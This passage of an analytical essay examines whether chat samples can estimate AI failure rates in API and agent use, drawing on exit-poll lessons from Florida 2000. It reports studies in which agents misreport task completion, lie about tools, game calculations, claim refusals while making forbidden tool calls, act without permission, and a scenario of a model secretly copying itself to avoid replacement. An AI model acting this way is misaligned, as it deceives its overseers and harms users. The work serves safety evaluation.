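| Benchmark | API minus app, GPT 5.3 Instant | API minus app, GPT 5.4 Thinking | Error with the old gap added | Error with no correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science exams) | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| HellaSwag (completing a scene) | −3.0 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
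| MMLU (academic subjects) | 2.8 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| WinoGrande (filling in a blank) | 7.3 | 19.0 | 11.7 | 19.0 |
| BBQ (social bias) | −2.4 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.0 |
| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| AITA (sycophancy) | −3.0 | 9.2 | 12.2 | 9.2 |

The correction reduced the error on six of the nine benchmarks, and the average error fell from 5.0 points to 4.6. Much of that improvement came from WinoGrande, where the corrected forecast was still off by almost 12 points. The correction increased the error on the three benchmarks where the gap had changed direction, including both benchmarks about how a model treats people. Two models are far too few to tell whether this pattern is general.

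Gemini 3 Flash allows another test, because the team measured the same model at two reasoning settings. On BBQ the gap was 3.0 points at the low setting and 2.9 at the high one, so the assumption held almost exactly on the benchmark where it failed for ChatGPT. But over all nine benchmarks, using the gap at the low setting to predict API scores at the high one gave an average error of 2.9 points, compared with 2.1 with no correction. The sycophancy gap alone shrank from 19.0 points at the low setting to 7.8 at the high one.

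The Princeton results are less encouraging. GPT-4o's score for harmful behaviour was 5.3 higher through the API than in the app. Adding that difference to GPT-5's app score of 2.26 predicts an API score of 7.56, but the actual score was 1.95. Assuming a constant ratio between the channels instead predicts about 3.9, still twice the actual score. Using the app score unchanged would have been off by only 0.3.

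In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) also found gaps that changed direction, this time in answers to medical questions. They took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and put each one to ChatGPT and the API three times. They used GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Thinking, the same models as in the BBQ example, so this doesn't test the assumption on new models. It does cover different behaviours.

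With GPT 5.3 Instant, 98.0 percent of ChatGPT's replies invited the user to continue, for instance by asking for more information, compared with 70.7 percent through the API. With GPT 5.4 Thinking, the figures were 67.3 percent in ChatGPT and 98.7 percent through the API. Using the 27.3-point gap from GPT 5.3 Instant to estimate the API figure for GPT 5.4 Thinking would have predicted 40.0 percent, almost 59 points too low. ChatGPT's answers were also easier to read than the API's with GPT 5.3 Instant but harder to read with GPT 5.4 Thinking.

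The medical content differed much less. Pu and colleagues listed the diagnoses, tests and other clinical concepts that each reply added to what the patient had written. They divided the number of concepts two replies shared by the number that appeared in either. For GPT 5.3 Instant, this overlap averaged 65 percent between repeated replies in the same channel and 62 percent between replies from different channels. For GPT 5.4 Thinking, the averages were 62 and 59 percent. Asking the same question twice in one channel changed the clinical content almost as much as switching channels did. An evaluator interested only in which conditions and tests appear in a reply would lose little by using the other channel, although the study did not check whether the advice was correct.

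Many of the gaps in the Stanford audit were small too. In 30 of the 63 combinations of system and benchmark, the two channels differed by no more than 2 points. Some of this agreement comes from easy questions, since two scores close to 100 percent can't be far apart. But where the gap is small, a reweighted chat sample could give a reasonable estimate for the API. On sycophancy, the channels differed by at least 7.8 points for six of the seven systems, so reweighting would be risky there.

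### Failures too rare for these tests

All these studies measured behaviour common enough to appear in a few hundred questions. The failures in OpenAI's deployment simulation were far rarer, often fewer than 100 per 100,000 replies, and a model that agrees across channels on common mistakes could still differ on rare ones. If a failure occurred 10 times per 100,000 requests in one channel and 20 times in the other, researchers would need about 235,000 requests in each channel for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

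Outside researchers would struggle to ask 235,000 questions. Wang and colleagues limited themselves to 150 every three hours to avoid burdening the services and triggering their bot defences. At that pace, the test would take more than six months, and the companies would probably update their models several times before it ended. Abraham and Bucknall also found that six of the nine companies' terms of service restrict benchmarking or certain competitive uses in ways that could discourage independent tests.

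A developer could run the comparison on its own servers in much less time, using the app's real system prompt and filters. It would draw a random sample of chat requests, have the same model version answer each one under the app's conditions and the API's, and repeat the test whenever either set of conditions changed. To test API products that add their own instructions, it would also need to get those instructions from its customers.

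## Do chat samples contain the situations that agents meet?

Sending the same request through two channels is informative only if both channels receive such requests. Suppose someone tells an assistant to clean up the generated files in a Downloads folder, and it permanently deletes a file they wanted to keep. An agent with access to the folder can make this mistake, but a chatbot without tools can only write text. An evaluator would therefore find no examples of the mistake in the chatbot's conversations, however many they read.

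Reweighting can't fill this gap. Suppose 20 percent of an agent's tasks involve deleting files, and the other 80 percent resemble chats and fail 10 times per 100,000. The chat-like tasks contribute 8 failures per 100,000 tasks overall. The file tasks could contribute anything from 0 to 20,000, because the chat sample has no failure rate for them. If the evaluator leaves them out and scales up the rest, the estimate is 10 per 100,000, which is correct only if file tasks fail at the same rate as chat-like ones.

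Pollsters rarely have this problem with postal voters, who choose from the same candidates as people at the polling station. Every choice a postal voter can make therefore also appears in the exit poll. Interviewers may meet very few housebound people over 80 and have to weight those few heavily, but they still meet people who chose each candidate. The closest electoral parallel to the agent is Northern Ireland, which British forecasters leave out of their model.

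Chat samples do contain some related mistakes, such as the badly written spreadsheet macro that made a ChatGPT user lose data. But that user ran the macro and could have made a backup first. An evaluator can use such cases to estimate how often a model writes careless code for deleting things, but not how often an agent would run that code without checking.

An agent also reads different material. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, give four reasons why a model's answers to questions may not match its conduct as an agent: the inputs differ, the possible actions differ, an agent's actions change what it sees next, and the surrounding software may change how it reasons. To illustrate the difference in inputs, they describe a company that is about to replace a model. In the questionnaire version, the model reads a short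 description of the situation, learns that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. In the agent version, the news is in one email among others about lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and office gossip. The agent would have to notice the email and work out its significance before it could do anything wrong. The argument is a reason to doubt chat-based tests, but it doesn't measure the difference, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young regard as an open empirical question.

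### The failures that old chats predicted worst

OpenAI's study of WildChat, the public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, gives one measure of the problem. Sheahan and Carroll marked six of their 19 categories of failure as the most relevant to agentic use:

- misrepresenting how much of a task is complete
- promising to work in the background
- fabricating facts
- lying about tools
- calculator hacking
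- concealing uncertainty

The raw errors of the WildChat forecasts were about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. The forecasts were also significantly worse by a scoring rule designed for rare events, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

A few enormous misses probably account for most of the average error of 37 in the six categories. Over all categories, 95 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The six categories supplied nearly a third of the forecasts, so at least five in six of their forecasts must also have been within that factor. The mean error over eight categories of dishonest or unhelpful conduct, which include these six, was only a factor of 3.6, so the two averages evidently give different weight to extreme cases. The enormous misses are still a serious weakness, because an outside evaluator has no production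 data to show which forecasts they are.

The age and length of the chats explain much of this. Most WildChat conversations are very short, so they rarely include a long task on which a model could exaggerate its progress. People using a chatbot in 2023 also had little reason to ask it to keep working while they were away.

Old chats can reveal a failure that involves a tool if evaluators supply the tool. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat at roughly its real rate, because the behavior required only a sum to work out and a browser to misuse. Evaluators can easily add a browser to an old conversation, but not a folder of somebody's work, so if they replayed a chat from 2023 and gave the model a delete command, it would have no files to delete.

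Sheahan and Carroll compared their forecasts with ChatGPT traffic, which contains far fewer agentic conversations than Codex traffic. Their result therefore doesn't measure how inaccurate WildChat would be for coding agents or the API. The errors might well be larger for these uses, because the tasks are even less like the old chats, but that is a guess. Williams and colleagues say more agentic products would need separate validation.

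### Harmful requests with and without tools

Researchers can create overlap by giving a model the same task twice, once as a chat message and once with tools. Most studies that do this use harmful requests, because a refusal is fairly easy to recognise. In an early example, Kumar and colleagues tested a browser agent built on GPT-4o. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) reports that the agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours after people reworded the requests, although GPT-4o refused the same requests in chat.

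More recent comparisons separate the possible causes better. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, took harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a public test set for agents, and gave them to eight open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The researchers kept the request the same and changed the instructions and tools around it. The percentages of requests that four of the models refused were:

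| Model | Chat | Agent's instructions but no tools | Tools and an instruction to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 78.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 29.5 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 45.4 |

An agent's instructions made little difference without the tools. With the tools, refusals fell in all eight models, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points.

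In chat, Gemma-4-12B and Llama-3.1-8B refused almost equally often. With tools, Gemma's rate of failing to refuse rose by a factor of 3.4 and Llama's by a factor of 15. An evaluator could not have seen this difference coming from the chat results, and a correction based on either model would have been badly wrong for the other.

These models are fairly small, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the researchers switched off extended reasoning where they could, so the exact rates may not apply to the leading commercial models. The researchers also had to score the two conditions differently, using a language model to recognise refusals in chat and software to look for harmful tool calls. This difference in scoring can hardly explain a fall from 94 to 10 percent.

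Another design starts from requests that a model has already refused in chat. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, and defined 20 forbidden actions, such as retrieving protected data without approval. Across five open-weight models, 10 to 52 percent of the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat led to a forbidden tool call under ordinary prompting. The rules flagged 1.4 to 3.4 percent of harmless requests, so false alarms can explain only a small part of these results.

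Qwen3-14B refused 75 percent of harmful requests in chat, but with tools it had the worst result, making a forbidden call for 52 percent of the requests it had refused. Command R 7B refused 67 percent in chat and had the lowest rate of forbidden calls, at 10 percent. But it used a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low rate doesn't necessarily mean it is more careful. If a later version used tools more often, its failure rate could rise sharply. The wording of the requests also changed when the models had tools, so the study can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the tools.

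Evaluators can miss such failures even when they have the agent's record, if they grade it like a chat. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six leading models simulated tools in six regulated fields and tried to get them to retrieve or change forbidden data. All six sometimes refused in writing while making the forbidden call, and a grader that reads only the final message would count these cases as refusals. With neutral instructions, such cases made up 21 percent of GPT-5.2's test conversations and 2 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. When the instructions stressed safety, the researchers still found 219 cases across the six models.

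The difference is smaller when tools only help a model examine something. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models that accept images as well as text. The tools let the models zoom in on a picture, read text in it, label objects or run code on it, but the models produced a written answer with or without them. With tools, the share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 2.3 points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, and every model's share rose on all three benchmarks.

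The team also replaced the zoom tool with a fake one that returned the original picture. The failure rate was 34.0 percent with the real tool and 34.2 percent with the fake one, so the extra visual detail was probably not the main cause. An evaluator couldn't correct for this effect by finding chats that included the same details.

### Ordinary tasks with and without tools

Refusals of harmful requests are only indirect evidence about the deleted file, because asking an assistant to tidy a folder is harmless. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests cases of this kind. One pair of scenarios uses the Downloads instruction. In the first, the agent would move a generated thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the second it would delete the thumbnail permanently. The question in each is whether the model should go ahead or ask the user first.

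Ten models first judged a proposed action in each of 48 scenarios. They then received the same scenarios as tasks, with simulated tools, and could ask the user a question. Every model asked less often when it had to act than when it judged. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask for permission in 47.5 percent of its judgements, but ended 4.2 percent of the tasks with a question. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the figures were 40.0 and 6.7 percent.

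Someone who had only the judgements would greatly overestimate how often these agents check before acting. Asking less isn't always worse, though, because an assistant that checks everything with the user saves no time. Pochampally can't say what caused the drop. In the judging test, the model saw a proposed action and a list of responses that included asking permission, whereas in the tool test it had to work out the action itself and nothing mentioned permission. Switching between equivalent versions of the judging question also changed how often a model chose to act, by up to 52.5 points.

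The gap largely disappeared when written rules specified what the model should do. Three of the models chose correctly in at least 97 percent of cases with such rules, and they made no mistakes in 17 retail decisions with working tools. Chat results may therefore be more informative about a customer-service agent with a detailed policy than about an assistant following a vague instruction about somebody's files.

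The strongest evidence of agreement comes from *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), which tested six leading models on bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and whether they refused the right requests. It put the same questions to each model directly and through three scaffolds (software that organises a model's work as an agent), and scored 60,112 answers. One scaffold let the model reason in steps and use a few simple tools. Another had a second copy of the model criticise its answer. With results pooled over all models and benchmarks, each of these two scaffolds changed the safety score by only 0.8 points, within the two points that Gringras had set in advance as a negligible difference.

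The third scaffold split each question into smaller ones, answered them separately and combined the results. It lowered the pooled score by 7.3 points, partly because the smaller questions usually left out the multiple-choice options. Pooling hid large differences between models. On sycophancy, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Agreement in two of the three scaffolds shows that agent software doesn't automatically change a model's behaviour. But the models were still answering text questions. Their tools were a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad, and they used them in only about a quarter of the runs that offered them. The study's design made the chat and agent samples overlap almost completely. An evaluator could reasonably use chat data for an agent that reads documents and answers questions about them, but Gringras's results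 offer little support for doing so when the agent can delete the documents.

### The limits that remain without overlap

An evaluator who knows nothing about the missing channel can still set limits on the overall failure rate R. The missing channel can't fail less than never or more than always, so with w as its share of use and r_s as the sampled rate,

(1 − w)r_s ≤ R ≤ (1 − w)r_s + w

If a model fails 10 times per 100,000 chats and agents account for 30 percent of its use, the overall rate lies between 7 per 100,000 and just over 30 percent. A pollster who missed 30 percent of voters would have a range of the same width:

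| | Rate in the sample | Lowest possible overall | Highest possible overall | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's vote | 52% | 36.4% | 66.4% | 1.8 |
| Model's failures | 0.01% | 0.007% | 30.007% | about 4,300 |

Both ranges are 30 points wide, because the width is always w. An error of that size is large but imaginable for the pollster, whereas for the evaluator it's the difference between a rare fault and an unusable product.

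Common sense also helps the pollster more than the evaluator. A large group of voters is unlikely to support a major candidate unanimously or not at all. If the candidate has between 35 and 65 percent among the missing voters, the overall share is between 46.9 and 55.9 percent. An evaluator has no comparable experience of agents, so agent failure rates of 1 and 1,000 per 100,000 may both seem possible. Those rates would put the overall figure at 7.3 or 307 per 100,000, a 42-fold difference.

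The evaluator could narrow the range by assuming that agents fail at most m times as often as chats. The overall rate is then at most r_s(1 + w(m − 1)), which is sensitive to the choice of m. In the study by Takehi and colleagues, failures to refuse rose by about a fifth on average, which corresponds to a multiplier of 1.2 and a limit of 10.6 per 100,000. The multiplier of 3.4 for Gemma-4-12B gives 17.2, and the multiplier of 15 for Llama-3.1-8B gives 52. None of these multipliers concerns accidental damage, so they aren't a sound basis for estimating how often an agent deletes the wrong file.

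Working backwards from an unacceptable rate may be more useful. In this example, the overall rate reaches 100 per 100,000 only if agents fail 310 times per 100,000, or about once in 320 tasks. By the rule of three, 1,000 randomly chosen agent tasks without a failure would be enough to rule that out, which no amount of chat data could do.

### Ranking models instead of estimating rates

The best reply to this is that many failures may have a common cause. A model rewarded in training for confident answers might invent a source in a chat and, as a coding agent, claim to have run tests that it never ran. Chats contain no test runs, but they could still show which models are prone to this kind of dishonesty. Evaluators could then rank models correctly from chat data, even without knowing how often the agents fail.

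Sheahan and Carroll found evidence for this view. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained any behaviour it considered misaligned. They compared the resulting ranking with published results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates artificial multi-turn conversations to look for dangerous conduct such as deception or undermining human oversight. The 11 models that appeared in both sets were ranked almost identically, with a correlation of 0.97, and 53 of the 55 pairs of models were in the same order.

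The two rankings may agree because ordinary chats reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour in more dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll offer a more cautious explanation, that Petri's overall score depends heavily on common faults such as invented facts and poorly judged refusals. Both rankings would then measure general quality, and their agreement would be little evidence about rare, dangerous conduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is correct.

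They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A judge based on an older model, o3, produced nearly the same ranking, but OpenAI made that model too. Some of the agreement between the two tests may reflect progress over time. If newer models do better on both tests, a list sorted by release date would resemble both rankings.

Neither ranking was based on failures in real use. Sheahan and Carroll ranked OpenAI's own models separately in each category of failure, and the correlation between the WildChat and production rankings averaged 0.57. A lower figure is unsurprising because differences between a few similar models from one company are harder to detect than differences across the industry. But it is a better guide to what an evaluator could expect when checking one kind of failure in closely related models.

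The matched studies test the idea more directly, because each measured the same models in both conditions. Only Pochampally reports a correlation between the two orders. The other three in this table are calculations from the published averages:

| Study | Models | Task with tools | Correlation between the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takehi and colleagues | 11 | Examine an image, then answer | 0.95 |
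| Rodríguez and colleagues | 8 | Act on a harmful request | 0.24 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 5 | Act on a harmful request | −0.10 |
| Pochampally | 10 | Carry out an ordinary task | −0.49 |

Chat results ranked the models well when the tools only helped them examine an image, and poorly or not at all when the models had to act. That pattern fits the overlap argument, but the evidence is thin. With so few models, only the correlation of 0.95 is clearly different from zero, and Pochampally's −0.49 is close to zero without the two Gemini models. In chat, seven of the eight models that Rodríguez and colleagues tested refused 89 to 100 percent of requests, which left little difference to rank them by. A developer should check a chat ranking against the agents in question before relying on it, though these results don't show that such rankings are useless for agents.

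There may be no single correct ranking of agents for chat tests to predict. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found that three well-known benchmarks of agent safety ranked the same 18 models differently, so a chat test that matched one ranking would disagree with another. One of the benchmarks asks models to spot unsafe behaviour, and a program that always answered "unsafe" would have scored higher on it than five of the 21 models with valid results.

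A sample can also rank models correctly but misestimate their failure rates. In the image study, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to refuse 13.6 percent of harmful requests without tools and 18.1 percent with them, while GLM-5V-Turbo went from 38.7 to 51.3 percent. A buyer choosing between the two by failure rate would make the same choice either way. But a developer with a release limit of 15 percent would approve Claude based on the results without tools and reject it based on the results with them.

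Chat results can at least help evaluators choose which situations to test. Within each of the ten models Pochampally tested, the scenarios in which the model more often judged that it should act tended to be those in which it called the proposed tool, with correlations between 0.41 and 0.75. A developer could use such easily collected judgements to find the situations in which an agent is most likely to go ahead without asking, then sample those situations more heavily when testing the agent with real tools.

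## How much use goes unsampled, and is it ever counted?

On election night in November 2000, the American television networks announced that Al Gore had won Florida and withdrew the announcement about two hours later. They relied on Voter News Service (VNS), a polling consortium they owned with the Associated Press. VNS had projected a Gore lead of 7.3 points, according to the World Socialist Web Site (2001), but before the recounts began George W. Bush was ahead by about 1,800 votes out of almost six million. One of several causes of the error was that VNS misjudged how many people had voted where no interviewer could meet them.

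CBS News' *More Money Would Have Helped* gives figures from VNS's internal review. VNS expected absentee (postal) ballots to make up 7.2 percent of the total, but they made up 12 percent. It expected them to favour Bush by 22.4 points more than election-day votes did, and the actual difference was 23.7 points.

If absentee ballots are a share w of the vote and favour Bush by g points more than the rest, they move the statewide lead towards Bush by w × g. VNS expected a share of 7.2% and a gap of 22.4 points, which gives a shift of 1.6 points. The actual share was 12% and the actual gap was 23.7 points, which gives 2.8 points. Using the actual share with VNS's expected gap gives 2.7 points. So about 1.1 of the 1.2 points of error came from underestimating the number of absentee voters, and hardly any from misjudging their preferences.

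Since the final result was almost even, these figures also imply that Gore led by about 2.8 points among people who voted on election day. An exit poll that measured those voters perfectly would have predicted the wrong winner.

Konner, in *The Case for Caution*, gives different expectations. Konner, a journalism professor who helped review CNN's coverage, reports that VNS expected an absentee share of 7.5 percent and a difference of only 15.3 points:

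| Source | Expected share | Expected difference | Expected shift | Actual shift | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBS News | 7.2% | 22.4 points | 1.6 points | 2.8 points | 1.2 points |
| Konner | 7.5% | 15.3 points | 1.1 points | 2.8 points | 1.7 points |

Konner's version better fits VNS's own breakdown of its 7.3-point error, as the World Socialist Web Site reported it. VNS attributed 2.6 points to the exit polls, 2.6 to its choice of an earlier election for comparison, 1.7 to absentee votes and 0.4 to quality control. On Konner's figures, misjudging the absentee share accounts for 0.7 to 1.1 of the 1.7 points, depending on which mistake one corrects first. Misjudging the size of the missing group therefore caused either nearly all of the absentee error or about half of it.

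### A share that VNS could have known

VNS had reason to expect more absentee voters than the 7.2 percent it estimated. *Absentee Vote Did It for Bush* (Los Angeles Times, 2001) reports that about one Florida voter in 11 voted absentee in 1996, and *How They Blew It* (Shepard, 2001) reports that network analysts expected about 10 percent in 2000. Using 10 percent with the 22.4-point difference would have halved the error, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

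A telephone poll could have measured both how many people voted absentee and which candidates they preferred. VNS ran such polls in California, Oregon and Washington, where it expected many absentee votes, but not in Florida, largely because of the cost.

VNS also understated how uncertain its projection was. Paul Biemer, a statistician at the Research Triangle Institute who reviewed its methods, told a House committee that the estimates shown to the networks did not reflect the possible absentee bias. Murray Edelman, VNS's editorial director, replied at the same hearing that he had no single number to put into the system and had given the networks the information separately (U.S. Congress, 2001).

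That omission may have mattered. Shepard reports that at 7:50 p.m. VNS's model had Gore 5.4 points ahead with a score of 3.2, and that a score of 2.6 was enough to call the state. If the score was the lead divided by its standard error, as seems likely from these figures, subtracting the 1.2-point absentee error from the lead would have reduced the score to about 2.5. The same calculation with the 7.3-point lead in VNS's account gives about 2.7. Either way, the correct absentee figures would have put the score very close to the threshold.

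The networks' second mistake that night, when they gave Florida to Bush, also involved an estimate of unseen votes. Shortly after 2 a.m., VNS estimated that 179,713 votes were still unreported. CBS News puts the true number at more than 359,000. With Bush apparently about 51,400 votes ahead, and ignoring minor candidates, Gore would have needed 64 percent of the smaller number to catch up, but only 57 percent of the larger one. An error in one county's results had also inflated Bush's apparent lead.

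### What developers publish about their channels

The AI equivalent of Florida's 12 percent is each channel's share of a model's use. Developers have records of the traffic on their own servers, but they publish only partial information about it.

The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers more channels than most studies of chat data. In the June 2026 edition, Claude's developer, Anthropic (2026), says that most use a year earlier was conversation between a person and the model. It reports that long agentic tasks have since grown quickly in its agent products, Claude Code and Cowork, and concludes that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI.

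The June report covers chat, Cowork, Claude Code and API traffic that comes directly to Anthropic. It mainly describes what people do within these products, not how total use is divided among them. It doesn't count API requests made through another company's cloud, such as Amazon Bedrock, as direct traffic. When Anthropic first included API data, in September 2025, it had only what it called "a large fraction" of the direct traffic.

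The boundaries between channels also vary. The Decoder, reporting on February 2026 data, describes coding as moving from the Claude.ai chat product to the API, where Claude Code made up a growing share. In June, Anthropic reported on Claude Code separately but combined chat with Cowork for many of its results. A reader who treats every "Claude conversation" as a chat therefore cannot work out the share of agentic use.

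As programmers leave the chat app, the unsampled share of use grows, which changes the weights. A chat sample also contains fewer coding cases to reweight when estimating failures in coding elsewhere.

The share of use that goes unsampled also depends on the model. Anthropic reports that Opus, its more capable line of models, served 54 percent of Claude Code sessions but only 10 percent of chat and Cowork conversations. Suppose Claude Code had 20 percent of all sessions and chat and Cowork had the other 80 percent. Of every 100 sessions, Opus would then serve 10.8 in Claude Code (0.2 × 54) and 8 in chat and Cowork (0.8 × 10). An evaluator who sampled only chat and Cowork would miss 20 percent of all sessions but 57 percent of Opus sessions.

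In OpenAI's deployment-simulation study, Williams and colleagues name the kinds of traffic they excluded but don't say how large each one is. Readers therefore can't tell whether the filtered ChatGPT traffic was most of OpenAI's use or a small part of it.

Usage shares also depend on when the sample is taken. The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's index (Anthropic, 2026) used data from 5 to 12 February, the period in which the company released Opus 4.6. Continuous sampling has since shown how much usage can change within days. In the June data, personal use rose from about 35 percent of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to just under 50 percent at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the American tax deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. A share from one week can therefore be out of date by the next, whereas Florida's absentee share took four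 years to rise from one voter in 11 to one in eight.

Even if the shares were known, the failure rate in the missing channel would remain the bigger uncertainty. In the earlier example, the model fails 10 times per 100,000 in the chat app and 50 times per 100,000 elsewhere. If the unsampled share could be anywhere from 20 to 60 percent, the overall rate would lie between 18 and 34 per 100,000. But if the share were known to be 40 percent and the failure rate elsewhere could be anywhere from 5 to 500 per 100,000, the overall rate would lie between 8 and 206.

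### Users, messages, tokens and tasks

Votes come in one unit, since each voter casts one ballot. AI use has several, and each gives the channels different weights.

According to Anthropic, the median conversation that produces a blog post or article in chat or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one has a single human prompt. Counting typed messages would therefore give chat and Cowork about 13 times as much weight as Claude Code for the same article.

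Counting tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, produces a different imbalance. Among work conversations in chat and Cowork, those in which people build an app use more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation uses about a fifth as many as the median. A token count would therefore give a conversation about building an app at least 15 times as much weight as an explanation.

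Users are hard to count by channel because many people use several. For a survey, Anthropic looked at up to 20 sessions from each of about 9,700 respondents across Claude.ai, Cowork and Claude Code. Someone who used all three would count as a user of each, so the channels' shares of users could add up to well over 100 percent.

An invented company with 1,000 users, none of whom uses both of its products, illustrates the effect:

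| Measure, over one week | Chat app | Coding agent | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Completed tasks | 9,000 | 3,000 | 25% |
| Messages typed by people | 45,000 | 3,000 | 6% |
| Tokens | 18 million | 180 million | 91% |

All four shares are correct, but a failure rate should be weighted only by the share measured in the same unit. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 chat tasks and 50 of every 100,000 agent tasks go wrong. Weighting these rates by share of tasks gives the overall failure rate, 20 per 100,000 tasks. Weighting them by messages gives 12.5 and by tokens gives 46, but neither figure is a failure rate per task, per message or per token.

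The choice of unit can change which channel has the higher failure rate. In the table, a chat task has five replies, so 10 failures per 100,000 tasks is 2 per 100,000 replies. If an agent takes 100 actions per task, 50 failures per 100,000 tasks is 0.5 per 100,000 actions. The agent's failure rate is then five times the chatbot's when measured per task, but a quarter of the chatbot's when agent actions are compared with chat replies.

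Completed tasks are probably the best unit for most purposes, because a task is what a user wants done, but they are also the hardest to define. A developer can count tokens automatically, but someone has to decide whether a week of work on one program is one task or thirty. If a developer published its channel shares in several units and defined each one, evaluators could choose the unit that matches their failure rates.

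### Finding the missing rate by subtraction

If someone counted the failures in every channel together, evaluators could work out the missing rate without sampling the missing channel. With w as the unsampled share, r_s as the rate in the sampled channels and R as the overall rate, the formula from the first section rearranges to

r_u = (R − (1 − w)r_s)/w

In the running example, R is 26 per 100,000, r_s is 10 and w is 0.4. The sampled channel contributes 6 of the 26, and dividing the remaining 20 by 0.4 gives the missing rate of 50.

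The same subtraction works for Florida. The statewide margin was about zero, and Gore led by about 2.8 points among the 88 percent who voted on election day. Those voters contributed 0.88 × 2.8, or 2.5 points, to his statewide margin. Absentee voters must have cancelled this, so Bush led among them by 2.5/0.12, or about 21 points.

Subtraction magnifies errors when the missing channel is small. With w at 0.4, an error of 2 per 100,000 in the overall rate changes the missing channel's calculated rate by 5 per 100,000. If the missing channel had only 5 percent of use, the same error would change it by 40. An error in w also changes the result. In the running example, the missing channel's calculated rate would be 63 if the evaluator took w to be 0.3, and 42 if the evaluator took it to be 0.5.

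The method therefore works better for a large missing channel than for a small one. It also checks the data, since a negative answer would mean that at least one figure was wrong or that the figures counted different things.

All of this requires an overall rate covering every channel. Election officials have to produce a total because it decides who takes office, but AI developers have no similar reason to add up failures across their products.

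### A check that uses the same traffic

OpenAI's post-release check of its GPT-5.4 forecasts does not supply such a total. Williams and colleagues took both the forecasts and the outcomes from the same filtered ChatGPT traffic, so the study measures r_s after release but not R.

Treating r_s as the overall rate makes the subtraction useless. Put r_s in place of R, and the formula becomes

r_u = (r_s − (1 − w)r_s)/w = r_s

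The answer is r_s for any value of w. An evaluator who did this would conclude that the API and the coding agents fail exactly as often as ChatGPT, but only because they had assumed it in the calculation.

The electoral equivalent is to check an exit poll against only the votes cast in person on election day. A pollster who did this in Florida could have found Gore 2.8 points ahead in both and concluded that the poll was perfect. The comparison would have tested the interviews fairly, but it would not have shown who won the state.

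Williams and colleagues were right to compare like with like when testing their replay method. If they had compared a ChatGPT forecast with failures across all of OpenAI's products, they couldn't have told whether a discrepancy came from the method or from the difference between channels.

The limit applies to new kinds of failure as well as to rates. The team predicted that no new misbehaviour would occur at a rate above about 3 per 100,000 in ChatGPT traffic, and its audit after release found none. A new kind of failure that occurred only through the API would not have counted against that prediction.

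The team's work on Codex has the same structure, since both the simulated and the real behaviour came from employees' use of the agent. The study makes two comparisons, each within a different group of users, and neither measures behaviour in channels outside those groups.

### Obstacles to a full count

A developer that wanted a total would first need access to the traffic. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the developer does not store their requests or the model's replies. If the contract allowed it, the developer could still run a grader while handling each request and keep only the number of failures.

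That number could not be rechecked later, whereas election officials keep the ballots and can count them again. If researchers discovered a new kind of failure, as OpenAI's researchers did with calculator hacking, they could search stored ChatGPT conversations for earlier cases, but not conversations that nobody had kept.

Some use never reaches the developer. A cloud company may run the model for its own customers, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately. The developer doesn't see the failures of private copies or know how many requests they handle, so it doesn't know their share of total use.

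Combining reports from different hosts would also raise the question of whether the hosts were running the same system. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports that DeepSeek V3's behaviour varied between endpoints, the addresses to which programs send their requests, and between languages within a single deployment. A combined failure rate for "DeepSeek V3" might therefore be an average over several systems.

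Even a complete set of records would not contain every failure. If a coding agent introduces a fault that causes trouble a month later, the original session may look like a success.

The remaining difficulty is that AI graders can make mistakes, and developers have no independent count of the failures the graders should have found. Ballot counts can also go wrong, but officials can compare them with the number of people who voted. A U.S. congressional hearing record describes a case in Volusia County, Florida, where a faulty memory card took 16,000 votes away from Gore in a precinct with 585 registered voters. Officials could see that the figure was impossible because they knew that only 219 people had voted there.

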